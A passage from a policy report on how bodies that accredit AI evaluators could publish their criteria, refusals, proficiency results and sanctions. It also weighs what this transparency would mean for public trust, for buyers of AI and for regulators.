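| Criteria and pass marks | Whether the requirements measure skill, and how demanding they are | Live test questions and planted faults |
| The scope of each accreditation | Whether it covers the evaluation that a developer is citing | Nothing |
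| Refusals, suspensions and withdrawals, with reasons | How strict the body is and which evaluators have had problems | The names of refused applicants, and details of unfixed security flaws |
| Proficiency results, including failed attempts | How often evaluators find faults of each kind | Which faults the test contained |
| Sources of funding and the amount from each | Who could put pressure on the body | Personal details of small donors |
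| Complaints and their outcomes | Whether the body acts on evidence from outside | Complainants' identities |

Some of this is already normal in online age checks. AVPA's *How are providers tested, audited and certified?* states that certified providers appear on public registers, and that certifiers investigate complaints and can withdraw certificates. AVPA is the providers' trade association, so this describes how the system should work and is not independent evidence that it does.

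No single figure would be enough to judge an accreditation body. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the careful body refused 34 and the lax one refused 10. But a low refusal rate could mean either that the body was lax or that most applicants were good, and proficiency results would help to show which. If sound evaluators find 90 per cent of planted faults on average and the others find 60 per cent, the careful body's evaluators would find about 85 per cent and the lax body's 78 per cent. These averages are quite close, so a body should publish each evaluator's results as well as the average.

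Publishing scores can lead those being scored to game them. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices but also led some providers to select their patients. An evaluator scored publicly on its ordinary audits might similarly avoid difficult models. Proficiency tests largely prevent this because every evaluator examines the same item.

Publishing the names of refused applicants is harder to justify. A small group might not apply if one early refusal could ruin its reputation, and a group that is refused may do good work a year later. The accrediting body could instead publish the number of refusals and the main reasons for them. It should still name any evaluator that loses its accreditation, because clients and the public may be relying on its accredited status.

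### Whether visible sanctions help

A public suspension should reduce trust in the suspended evaluator. Its effect on trust in the accreditation body is harder to predict, because people might conclude either that the body is doing its job or that it should never have approved the evaluator. No experiment on AI labels has tested this directly.

The study of the bacteria tool suggests that accreditation could cause a backlash. When a certified tool performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this reduced their trust. An accreditation body that promised too much would probably suffer more from its first scandal than one that had published its error rate from the start.

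Bad ratings may also be useful. Pfeuffer's participants responded to low ratings as well as high ones. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards places with better grades. Both findings suggest that people can use unfavourable information when it is easy to understand, though neither shows that people came to trust the inspectors more.

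A long record without sanctions should worry outsiders. Suppose a body has accredited 20 evaluators, and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of a lapse serious enough to justify suspension. The chance of no such lapse in three years is only about 5 per cent:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

An accreditation body that has operated for some time without suspending any evaluator has probably missed something or decided not to act. Accreditation bodies should therefore publish their sanctions, even if this lowers average public trust, and explain what the evaluator did and how they found out.

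### Citizens, buyers and regulators

The evidence shows that citizens broadly support independent testing and say they trust a product modestly more when it has a label, but that they often misunderstand what the label means. Few people will read a register of evaluators, so the notice they see should state in one sentence what the accreditation covers and that it does not certify the model. Journalists and independent researchers can use the fuller record on the public's behalf if the accreditation body publishes it in a form that lets them compare evaluators.

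Companies that buy AI have more reason to study the details, and many of them can check a product's performance in use. Certification seems to matter to people choosing a service. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites survey research in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers said professional designations or certification were very important in choosing a financial adviser. But that survey covered individual investors rather than companies, and Erlei's participants were choosing AI systems, not evaluators. There is no good evidence on whether accreditation helps companies choose a better evaluator.

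*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that customers of AI cloud services need to trust both the provider and the technology. Accrediting an evaluator does not show that either can be trusted, so a bank buying a chatbot would still have to check how the provider handles its data and what the evaluator tested.

None of these surveys or experiments studied regulators, whom the law can empower to demand the evidence. A regulator that can read an unredacted report, interview the evaluator and order a second test should not rely on an accreditation label. NTIA argues that independence is crucial to sustaining public trust in evaluation results, but a regulator can also check whether an independent evaluator was right. If regulators publish how often their checks confirm accredited evaluators' conclusions, citizens and buyers will have a better reason to trust those evaluators than a label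 alone provides.
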